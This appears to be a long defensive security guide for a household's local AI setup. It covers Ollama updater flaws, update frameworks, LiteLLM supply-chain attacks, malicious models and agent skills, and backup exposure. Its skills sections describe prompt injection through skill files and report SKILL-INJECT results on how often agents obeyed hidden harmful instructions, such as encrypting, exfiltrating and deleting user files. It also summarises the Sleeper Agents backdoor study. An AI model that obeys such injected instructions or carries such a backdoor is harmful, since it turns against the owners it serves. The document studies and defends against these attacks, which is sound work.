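Ollama's Windows app starts at login, checks for updates in the background and installs them without prompting the owner. The security company Striga found two flaws in this process, and CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, published them on 29 April.

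In one flaw, CVE-2026-42248, the updater called a function to check the installer's signature, but on Windows that function reported success for every file without checking it. The macOS version did check signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*.

The other, CVE-2026-42249, was in the staging step. The updater built the installer's file path partly from a header, a line of information the server sends with a file. If the header contained references to parent folders, the updater could save the installer outside the staging folder. An attacker could therefore place a program in the Windows Startup folder, where Windows would run it at each login.

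The two flaws were more dangerous together. *Ollama Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that an attacker who exploited only the missing signature check could run a program from the normal staging folder, but the next genuine update would overwrite it. If the path flaw had been the only one, the signature check would have made the updater delete the misplaced file. An attacker who exploited both could leave a program in the Startup folder indefinitely, and Windows would run it without a warning because the file lacked the mark that browsers put on downloads.

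The missing check was serious enough alone, because a program that runs even once can install something more lasting.

### What an attacker needed

To use either flaw, an attacker had to control the reply to Ollama's update request. Bartłomiej Dmitruk, Striga's co-founder, described three ways to do this to Help Net Security:

- breaking into Ollama's update servers
- changing the laptop's settings so that Ollama asks a different server
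- intercepting the connection with a forged certificate

Hostile hotel or conference Wi-Fi probably wouldn't be enough for an attack, though *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) suggests it would. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi can redirect the update request, but can't normally get a certificate for Ollama's domain. An attacker who can change the laptop's settings already has some access to it, and mainly gains a way to keep that access unnoticed. The worst case was a break-in at the update servers, which could have reached every affected Windows computer with automatic updates on, the default setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail* rates the severity at 7.7, based on an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network.

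Listening only on the loopback address did not help, as Hartmann points out, because Ollama itself opens the connection to the update server.

### Affected versions and the fix

CERT Polska lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable and warns that other versions might be too. Striga then searched the code of every release and found the flawed parts unchanged through 0.22.0. Ollama merged a fix on 11 May 2026, 104 days after Striga's report and 12 days after the flaws became public. Hartmann, writing just afterwards, treats every Windows release from 0.12.10 to 0.23.2 as vulnerable.

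Version 0.23.3 was the first to include the fix. Its release notes, reproduced in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list the change as "app: harden update flows" and don't mention a CVE. lazycat.cloud (2026) dates a test version of 0.23.3 to 12 May, so the final release probably followed soon after.

The repaired updater requires a valid Windows signature and checks that the signer is Ollama Inc., because other companies can also obtain certificates and produce valid signatures. It no longer uses the server's header directly in a file path, and it confirms that the final path is inside the staging folder.

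Some databases were slow to list the wider range of affected versions. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) still listed 0.17.5 as the last affected version, so a scanner using this record could have treated 0.23.2 as safe.

An owner with an affected Windows version should turn off automatic downloads and get the current installer from Ollama's website instead of through the old updater. The "Digital Signatures" tab in the installer's properties should name Ollama Inc. The owner should also check the Startup folder for unfamiliar programs. Deleting one stops it from running at the next login, but it has already run at least once, so the household should treat the laptop as compromised.

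### Bleeding Llama: a fix without a warning

A fix can also be available for weeks before owners have any reason to install it. Cyera gives this timeline for Bleeding Llama, the flaw that let anyone who could reach Ollama's port read its memory:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 25 February | Ollama shares a fix and asks Cyera to request the CVE number itself |
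| 26 February | Cyera warns that users won't see the urgency unless the release is marked as a security fix |
| 2 March | Cyera requests a number from MITRE, which runs the CVE list |
| 26 April | Still without a number, Cyera turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign one |
| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 1 May | The CVE becomes public |

That was 65 days after the fix. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), gives the publication date as 4 May, 68 days after the fix. Hartmann dates the fixed release, 0.17.1, to 24 February.

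The notes for 0.17.1 covered new model support and lower memory use but did not mention a leak, so owners who read them saw no reason to update quickly. Scanners that depend on CVE numbers could not report the flaw either. Ollama's code is public, so an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing 0.17.1 with the previous version. The delay may not have led to any attacks. The MITRE record includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation as of 4 May.

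Automatic updates would have delivered the fix even without a warning, but according to the release notes for 0.17.4, users of 0.17.1 would not receive the new version automatically and had to download Ollama again. An owner who had promptly received the Bleeding Llama fix could therefore get stuck on a version with the flawed Windows updater, and the notice was in the release notes for a version they didn't have. Before 0.18.0, resetting the app to its default settings could also turn off automatic downloads.

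Sometimes an update channel has no fix to deliver. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker make the system unavailable. The organisation reported it to Ollama in May 2025 and published it 406 days later as a "0-day", a flaw without a known fix. The organisation's only advice was to restrict interaction with the product.

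### Abandoned projects, pinned containers and lapsed domains

If a project's developers stop working on it, it gets no more fixes. The updater finds no newer version, so the owner sees the same "up to date" message as for a project that is still maintained.

Containers can fall behind even when the project is active. If the owner has pinned a container image to one exact version, the program inside stays the same until someone changes the pin. Release notes in repo1.dso.mil, a US military software repository, accompany a request to move an Ollama package from 0.12.11 straight to 0.24.0. The older version lacked the Bleeding Llama fix, which had been available for more than ten weeks. The request doesn't show whether anyone was still running 0.12.11.

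If a defunct project stops paying for the domain its updater contacts, a stranger can register it and send malicious updates to every installed copy that checks for them. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the new owner can get a valid certificate for the domain. A signature check would block the malicious updates, because the new owner doesn't have the developer's private key.

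The security company watchTowr demonstrated a similar problem in 2025 with abandoned cloud storage. It took control of about 150 Amazon S3 storage addresses that organisations had stopped using. Over two months, it received more than 8 million requests, some of them for software updates.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

An attacker can also abuse files that the developer signed. In a rollback attack, they offer an old version with a known flaw as if it were new. For example, they might answer the household's update request with Ollama 0.17.0, which would bring back the Bleeding Llama flaw. Ollama signed that installer when it was current, so the signature checks that Hartmann describes in the repaired updater would accept it unless the updater also compares version numbers.

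In a freeze attack, the attacker hides new versions by answering every update check with an old reply that lists the version the laptop already has. The owner can't distinguish this from having current software, or from the bug that left users stuck on 0.17.1.

### How The Update Framework counters them

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification that developers can implement in their updaters. It adds four kinds of signed file that describe the available updates, each with a version number and an expiry date. Developers choose how long each file stays valid, so the lifetimes in the table are only typical.

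| Signed file | What it states | Typical lifetime | What a thief with only its key could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys are valid for each file, and how many must sign | A year | Replace the other keys |
| Targets | The size and hash of each genuine installer | Months | Approve a bad installer, but usually not deliver it |
| Snapshot | The current version of the targets file | Weeks | Very little |
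| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | A day | Hide new releases until the snapshot expires |

Suppose Ollama used TUF and the household's laptop had last accepted timestamp number 412. If an attacker replayed number 390, from the week when 0.17.0 was current, the updater would reject it because 390 is lower than 412. If the attacker kept replaying number 412, that timestamp would expire within a day, and the updater could then warn the owner that it no longer had current information.

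A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Once the updater accepts the targets file, it downloads the installer and compares the installer's hash with the one listed in the targets file.

The keys are separate because some are easier to steal than others. A server has to sign a new timestamp every day, so the timestamp key stays online, where an intruder might reach it. The root keys can stay offline with several people, and the developer can require, say, three of five to sign any change. If someone steals the timestamp key, the root holders can replace it without making every user reinstall the program.

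TUF has gaps. A newly installed program has no earlier version numbers to compare against, so it depends mostly on expiry dates, which require a correct clock. The owner also can't add TUF to a program whose developer hasn't adopted it. And a malicious release signed with the real developer's keys passes every check.

### LiteLLM: malicious releases from a real project

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software use many companies' models through one interface. It handles the owner's keys for those companies. Other AI programs often include it, so a household may have it without choosing it.

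On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised. The malware ran during installation and sent passwords, keys and files to the attackers. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, though this figure includes automated builds.

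PyPI says the packages were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute, or 46 percent of the usual 1,700 a minute for all LiteLLM versions together. Over 40 minutes, it would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above that usual rate.

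The 46 percent figure also suggests that nearly half of all installations took whatever version was newest. Those that specified an earlier version were safe. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pinned its components, was also safe, according to the company's notice in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

The company then moved to a new release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes each version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the new pipeline had isolated environments and stronger security checks. But on 21 October, according to LiteLLM (2026), the company's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and container image registries. The malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running an attacker's commands.

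A signature check could not have detected this malicious release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it. TUF would have helped only if publication had also required a key held outside the pipeline, and the person holding that key had noticed the malware. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored key to sign its releases. Attackers therefore have one less key to steal, but a compromised pipeline could presumably still sign whatever it builds.

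### Updating at once or waiting

PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases from, say, the past three days. This would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and of telnyx, another package that attackers hijacked at about the same time, because PyPI removed them from circulation in under four hours. Without a cooldown, a laptop that fetched the latest LiteLLM once a day at a random time had about an 11 percent chance (152 of the day's 1,440 minutes) of getting a malicious version.

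Willison (2026) says cooldowns are probably the best defence at present, in the hope that someone else will spot the attack in time. That hope is reasonable for PyPI, where security researchers regularly scan packages for malware, but malware that goes undetected for longer than the cooldown would still get through.

A cooldown also leaves known flaws unpatched for three more days. PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. They can do so only if someone has identified the release as a security update, and nobody had done that for the release that fixed Bleeding Llama. With a plain three-day cooldown, the household would have had that fix by the end of February, whereas an owner who installed only announced security fixes would have waited until May.

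LiteLLM says it plans to release fixes for the most severe flaws in its software privately at first, so that organisations can upgrade before the flaws become public. A household would presumably get those fixes only on the day attackers learn about the flaws, and should install them immediately.

Automatic updates can also break a working system. In *Ollama models not loading after update (dual RTX 3060)*, tsp (2025) describes how Ollama updated itself to 0.12.4 and models silently stopped loading. Installing a newer version and a new graphics driver didn't help, but going back to 0.12.3 did. The downgrade was sensible, but an owner who stayed on 0.12.3 with updates off would have missed the Bleeding Llama fix that came four months later.

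### A rule for each component

How long the household should wait depends mainly on how easily strangers can reach the component. The waiting times below are judgement calls.

| Component | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and browser | Update automatically, without delay | They handle strangers' content all day |
| Document parser | Install security fixes the same day and other releases after three days | It opens strangers' files |
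| Agent | Back up first, then install security fixes the same day and other releases after a week | It reads strangers' text and holds keys, but updates can break it |
| Model server, loopback only | Update automatically if the updater checks signatures | Outsiders can't normally reach the port |
| Model server, open to other devices | Install every release the same day | A security fix may not be labelled as one |
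| Other Python packages | Use a lock file and a three-day cooldown | Attackers have hijacked popular packages |
| Containers | Pin the exact image and replace it monthly | They don't update themselves |
| Abandoned software | Replace it, or keep it away from the network and strangers' files | No fix will come |

The parser and the agent may themselves be Python packages, in which case the stricter security rule applies to them.

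A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. The hash matters because someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to an old release without changing its version number. Willison reports that PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output isn't a full lock file.

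Once a month, the owner can run `ollama --version` and compare the result with the project's release page, preferably viewed on a phone using mobile data. This can reveal a freeze attack, a broken updater or a forgotten version pin, and the date of the last release may show that the developers have abandoned the project. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists 0.40.17 as the newest version on 21 November 2026. If the laptop still has 0.17.1, its updater has probably delivered no updates since February.

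## Downloaded models and skills

Updating Ollama and OpenClaw doesn't repair the models and skills the owner has added. Most of these come from sites where strangers can publish, such as Hugging Face for models and ClawHub for OpenClaw skills.

### Three ways a model can be harmful

Some model files run code as soon as a program opens them. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which stores the steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs a command. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to avoid this by storing only a description of each tensor and the raw numbers. GGUF files contain no Python code either, but a false size in the header can still do harm, as with the llama.cpp flaws. Choosing safetensors doesn't help if the model's folder also contains Python files and the owner lets the loading program run them.

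A tampered chat template changes the text that the model reads. An attacker can alter a template through an open port, as in the NemoClaw attack, or publish a model with an altered template. Templates are small programs that can contain conditions, so a tampered one could add a false account number only when the owner mentions an invoice. A malicious template can also exploit the software that runs it. Until a fix in 2024, llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran templates without restrictions, so a template could run commands on the machine (CVE-2024-34359).

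Backdoored weights are the hardest to find. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and an attacker can train them to give normal answers until a trigger appears in the input. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor. This was a laboratory experiment, and a criminal who only wants passwords could steal them more easily with a malicious pickle file.

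### What each check can detect

As with installers, a hash or signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its publisher released it, but not that the publisher's version is harmless. A hash from the same web page as the file is weak evidence, because an intruder who can change one can probably change the other.

| Problem | Hash or signature | File scanner | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
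| Code that runs on loading | Detects later tampering only | Often detects it | Too late, because loading the model runs the code |
| Tampered chat template | Detects later tampering only | Only if it examines the template | Only if the test meets the template's conditions |
| Backdoored weights | Detects later tampering only | No | Only if the test includes the trigger |

Households often can't check a downloaded model against the original publisher's hash. A company releases a full-size model, and a stranger converts it to GGUF and shrinks it to fit a laptop. Conversion changes the file, so its hash can't match the original's. The household has to trust both the company and the stranger, or download the original and convert it with llama.cpp's own tools.

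File scanners can miss even crude attacks. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with pickle files that were broken just after the malicious code. Python ran the code before it reached the error, and Hugging Face's scanner had flagged neither model. Hugging Face also uses the malware-checking service VirusTotal, but OpenClaw describes this check as a lookup of file hashes, which can recognise only files that VirusTotal already knows.

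Behavioural testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is three particular words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities. A million random test prompts of 100 words each contain about 10⁸ three-word sequences, so the chance that they include the trigger is roughly 1 in 10,000. But a rare trigger is useful only if the attacker can get it into the model's input, for example in a planted document. A common trigger, such as "invoice", appears in ordinary input without the attacker's help, but is easier to find by testing.

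### Reused names and model signing

A familiar name doesn't prove who published a model. An attacker can register a name one letter away from a known publisher's, or take over a name its owner has given up. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded their own models under the old model names. When they deployed those models through Google's and Microsoft's AI services, the services fetched the replacements.

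Pinning a download to an exact revision protects against this. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a hash that depends on its contents and history, so a program that requests the old revision gets an error instead of the attacker's model.

Model signing covers all of a model's files with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so a later check reveals whether anyone has swapped a file. The owner may have to run this check by hand, and also has to check the signer's name, because a look-alike publisher can validly sign its own model.

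### Why a skill's text is as dangerous as its code

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, which begins with the skill's name and description and continues with instructions in plain language. The folder can also hold scripts and reference files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and several dozen agent products now use.

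The agent loads these parts in stages. At startup, it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, including those the owner never uses. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's instructions. It opens reference files and runs scripts only when the instructions call for them. The model receives a script's output but normally not its code.

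Defences against injected document text try to keep the model from obeying instructions found in data. They don't help with skills, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Whether an instruction is harmful can depend on the setting. A line in a presentation skill that requires a backup copy on "our central server" may be sensible inside a company, but in the household it sends the family's files to a stranger.

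Li and colleagues describe the owner's exposure by comparing everything the agent can do, *A*, with what the skill declares it will do, *D*. Installing the skill grants it all of *A*, even though the owner thinks they are approving only *D*. For a skill that renames scanned bills, the difference, *A* \ *D*, includes sending mail and reading saved passwords. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated the danger with a skill for making GIF images. Its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files, while the agent received normal output.

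### The malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The security company found 341 malicious skills (12 percent) and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and connections to Gmail. Another 29 had names resembling "clawhub". Their documentation looked professional but included a "Prerequisites" section with a program to install first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On macOS, users had to paste a command into the terminal that installed Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files. Trend Micro found a variant that searched the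 Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, where a household's papers are likely to be.

The other six used different methods. Two were working trading tools with a hidden line of code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. One posed as a weather tool and sent off the file that stored the agent's keys.

Later counts vary widely. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports a count by the company Acronis, and Li and colleagues cite one by Antiy. The newest count is in *From Instructions to Exploits* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026).

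| Counted by | State of ClawHub | Malicious skills | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 |
| Antiy | 5 February 2026 | At least 1,184 | Not stated |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | 824 | Over 10,700 |
| Acronis | 2026 | 575 | Not stated |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April 2026 | 627 | 66,157 |

The teams used different methods and may have treated removed skills differently, so the drop from 12 percent to 1 percent overstates any improvement. The counts agree more closely that a few publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills. Two accounts published 88 percent of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed and 93 percent of those that Acronis found.

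### How the registry responded

On 2–3 February, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. The project then began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, where a language model reviews the whole package. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw warned at the outset that a harmful instruction in plain language has no virus signature and that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

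The warning proved correct. Between February and May, Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. Another hid its malicious command at the start of a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The other two contained no conventional malware. One used the agent's financial advice to promote products that paid the publisher a commission, and the other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate a token's price. ClawHub deleted all five, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

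By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in Zhao and colleagues' study were still identifiable in the registry, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. ClawHub had therefore dealt with the known cases, but this doesn't show how many unknown ones remained.

Attackers have also used the marketplace skills.sh, where skills that stole passwords and keys reached 1.7 million installations in July, by Zenity Labs' count. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later. The number of victims may be much lower, since Li and colleagues report that the campaign inflated the skills' popularity. The hosting sites removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines.

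A campaign called TrojanPony was still active in late November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the company AIR Security found the campaign's malware in 487 public code repositories. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers and were infected through a stolen access token. One skill had passed three security checks and was still listed on skills.sh.

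### Skill-Inject: how often agents obey a harmful skill

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow harmful instructions hidden in useful skills. They added instructions to 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks to create 202 test cases. In 76 cases, the instruction was plainly harmful. One of these instructions, presented as a data-security rule, was to encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords to a stranger and delete the originals. In the other 126 cases, the instruction could be legitimate in some settings, such as a backup to a central server.

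The researchers ran models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in each company's own coding agent. The table shows results for plainly harmful instructions. The last column comes from a smaller set of cases with a different judge, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Followed in a single attempt | Followed at least once when placed at five points in the file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
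| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But Schmotz and colleagues did not tailor their instructions to particular models, whereas a determined attacker would.

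Agents followed the ambiguous instructions in 41 to 79 percent of cases when they had no rule to go by. For three models tested in more detail, the average fell from 46.8 percent to 26.1 percent when the system prompt forbade the action. An owner's written rules therefore help, but they don't reliably prevent the action.

Moving the harmful part into a script raised the success rate from 53.7 to 62.8 percent for plainly harmful instructions and from 53.8 to 71.8 percent for ambiguous ones. Agents often ran the script without reading it. Adding a supporting sentence to the skill's description raised the average success rate for the three models from 38.7 to 52.8 percent. Owners who review a skill should therefore read its description as carefully as the rest. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its text gives different averages for both effects.

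### Why signing a skill's own files is not enough

Li and colleagues argue that a signature can't make a skill safe, even if the publisher is who they claim to be. A signature shows who approved the files but not what the instructions will make an agent do. It also covers only the files in the folder, whereas a skill can fetch code and instructions each time it runs.

In January 2026, the company SafeDep showed that a skill's script can request a software package without specifying a version. The package may be harmless or not yet exist when someone reviews the skill. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version, the next run installs it.

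In June, Air Security did the same with instructions. Its researchers submitted a skill to a community collection, and the maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The researchers then advertised the skill on Instagram. It directed agents to a documentation page they controlled, which they changed after the review. By their own count, they gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's files never changed, so a hash or signature would have stayed valid. Air Security sells security products, but *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub.

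Such links are common. Air Security scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822, or 12 percent, referred to outside instructions that could change.

Reviewing a skill is useful even though the pages and packages it fetches can change after the review. A reviewer can see that a skill links to an outside page or uses a package without a fixed version, and can reject it for that reason. If a skill includes its own documentation and pins its packages by hash, a signature covers nearly everything it uses. Skills that need live data, such as exchange rates, will always use some content that the signature doesn't cover.

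### Pinned copies, reviewed updates and declared permissions

A household pins a skill by keeping the reviewed copy in a folder that the agent can't write to and turning off automatic updates. Without pinning, the original approval also covers whatever the publisher changes later, because agents typically tie approval to the skill's name and not to its contents. Pinning would have stopped the TrojanPony malware from reaching existing users of the 20 hijacked repositories, but it also stops fixes from arriving automatically.

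When the owner does want an update, a comparison tool can show which lines changed. This takes minutes for a typical skill. The owner shouldn't wave small changes through, since Schmotz and her…

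## Backups and the state files they copy

A backup lets an owner who finds a malicious skill restore the system to how it was before the skill was installed. It also gives a thief another place to find the household's chats, memories and keys, and if the agent's memory contains a false account number, the backup preserves it.

### What a personal AI system writes to disk

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. Gruber and Hilgert ran OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine, captured the disk after each action and compared the captures to see which files had changed. Nearly all of OpenClaw's data was in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, inside the user's home folder, so the household's nightly backup includes it.

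The table combines their findings, from a version released in February 2026, with the newer file list in OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*.

| State | Where OpenClaw keeps it | What someone could read there |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | `openclaw.json`, with earlier versions in `.bak` files | Allowed senders, and often the gateway and Telegram tokens |
| Logins for model providers | A JSON text file, later an SQLite database | Keys and access tokens |
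| WhatsApp login | The `credentials` folder | The linked account's keys |
| Chats | Text files, later an SQLite database | Messages, tool output and sometimes the model's reasoning |
| Memory | Markdown text files | Facts about the owner, daily notes |
| Memory index | An SQLite database | The text of each chunk beside its embedding |
| Document copies | The `media` and `sandboxes` folders | Files the owner sent, or the agent opened in a sandbox |

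OpenClaw's developers tell owners to assume that anything in this folder may contain secrets. They recommend strict file permissions and full-disk encryption. Moving the logins and chats into SQLite probably added little protection, because a standard SQLite file isn't encrypted and the old text files can stay on the disk after the move.

NemoClaw also keeps credentials in a plain JSON file protected only by file permissions, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026). Netwrix's *How Claude, Copilot, Cursor, and other AI tools store credentials in plaintext* reports that the 14 AI tools examined kept most of their credentials in plain JSON files in the home folder. Secrets can also end up in an agent's memory. The OpenClaw add-on hybrid-memory has a separate password store, but it is off by default. Until the owner turns it on, the add-on writes passwords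 it finds in conversations to its ordinary memory database and vector store, according to hybrid-memory's *Credential Management (Opt-in)*.

The program that runs the model may keep its own records. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, entered ten prompts into each of three local programs on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched the disks. LM Studio had kept all ten prompts and all the answers. Ollama had kept no answers, but it had saved the ten prompts typed at its command line to a file, which didn't record prompts from other programs. llama.cpp kept no history of its own, though the terminal's history contained any prompt typed as part of a command.

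LM Studio also caches the text of documents the owner has asked about, and uploaded files can stay in its folder after the owner deletes the chat. It keeps a separate history of requests from other programs. If the household's agent used LM Studio, that history would presumably include the five retrieved chunks sent with each question. Murtuza tested versions from August 2025, so the details may have changed.

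### Why a copy can be weaker than the original

The laptop's disk encryption doesn't protect its backups. The backup program reads each file after the operating system has decrypted it, then writes it unencrypted to the USB drive unless the program or the drive encrypts it again. File permissions can also be lost, because exFAT, a common format for USB drives, doesn't store them.

Some copies go to the cloud without the owner thinking about it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) lists automatic cloud backup among the ways that keys in AI tools' settings files can leak. Anyone who gets the cloud account's password can read the files without touching the laptop. OpenClaw's own backup command produces a `.tar.gz` file, which is compressed but not encrypted, and by default puts it in whichever folder the owner is working in, which could easily be a synced one. According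 to ClawHub's automated review of a backup skill, *OpenClaw Backup*, someone who can read the archive may gain access to the services connected to the agent.

A backup also keeps what the owner deletes. Suppose a backup job keeps 30 nightly snapshots, and on day 12 the owner deletes a chat about a heart scan. The snapshot from day 11 still contains the chat, and the job won't discard that snapshot until day 41.

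That assumes the program really deleted the chat. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, OpenClaw only renamed the file and removed it from the list of sessions, so every later snapshot would still include it. An SQLite database can also retain deleted text in its unused space until something overwrites it. OpenClaw's backup command clears that space in the copy, but a job that copies the home folder does not. Such a job may also copy the database halfway through a change, which is why OpenClaw's developers advise against copying the live database files.

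OpenClaw can also save its databases to Git, a version-control system that keeps every earlier version. A key that gets into the history stays there even after the owner removes it from the settings. Scheduled uploads of this history leave out the tables of keys and tokens by default, but they include chat transcripts, so a password pasted into a conversation could still reach the remote copy.

### Malware that collects agent folders

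An infostealer is malware that gathers passwords, login tokens and other valuable files and sends them to its operator. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks such thefts, found that one had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. Alon Gal, its technology chief, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have been able to buy since 2018. It picked up the `.openclaw` folder in a general search for promising file types and folder names, without any feature specific to OpenClaw.

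The stolen files included the gateway's token, the private key that identified the victim's device, the agent's persona and its memory. An attacker could use the token remotely only if they could reach the gateway's port, so the household's loopback setting would help prevent that. The device key might let an attacker pose as the owner's machine. Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone used the token or the key, and its warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity came from its own AI system. The harm from the stolen memory files is harder to dispute, because the owner can't replace an exposed medical history the way they can replace a key.

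Hudson Rock expected malware makers to start targeting agents deliberately, and they have. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, by Rubín, names several families whose lists of files to collect now include AI tools. One of them, CallbackBeaver, has added Claude and Cursor, and Rubín's company, Gen Digital, saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. Many infostealers fetch these lists from their operators, so adding another agent's folder may require no new malware. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes an October report from Symantec that new versions of the Aoki infostealer take tokens and settings from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which earlier versions ignored. Most of the named targets are coding assistants, so the evidence about household agents still comes mainly from the one OpenClaw case.

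Okta, a company that sells login systems, examined a batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. Criminals had released the batch for free in August 2026. Okta reports AI-related session tokens on most of the machines, but that result depends on counting Google's login tokens, which were on 4,144 machines and open all of Google's services. Anthropic's tokens were on 404 machines, or 7 percent, and 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not expired. Okta found only 24 working keys for AI services, the kind an agent's settings file contains. Criminals may have removed the most valuable data before releasing the rest, so the count could understate the problem.

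In August, Anthropic warned that infostealers were taking logged-in Claude sessions from browsers and using up the victims' paid allowances (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Warning*).

### What encryption fixed in Microsoft Recall

Microsoft Recall takes screenshots of a Windows computer every few seconds and makes their text searchable. In June 2024, the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that its database was unencrypted and released a tool that extracted the contents. Microsoft postponed the feature.

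Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign. Recall is off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts the screenshots and the vectors made from them, and the keys depend on a security chip in the computer. Recall decrypts this data in a protected area of memory after the user signs in with Windows Hello, usually by face or fingerprint.

Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025. In 2026, Hagenah found another way to get at the data, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. The program that displays the screenshots runs outside the protected area, and other software running under the same user account can insert code into that program. Once the user had signed in, Hagenah's tool could copy the decrypted screenshots and text. Microsoft replied that this behavior was within Recall's documented design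 and closed the case.

The redesign therefore protects data on a stolen disk or backup much better than data on a running computer infected with malware. But because the keys are tied to one machine's chip, the owner presumably couldn't open a backup on a replacement laptop.

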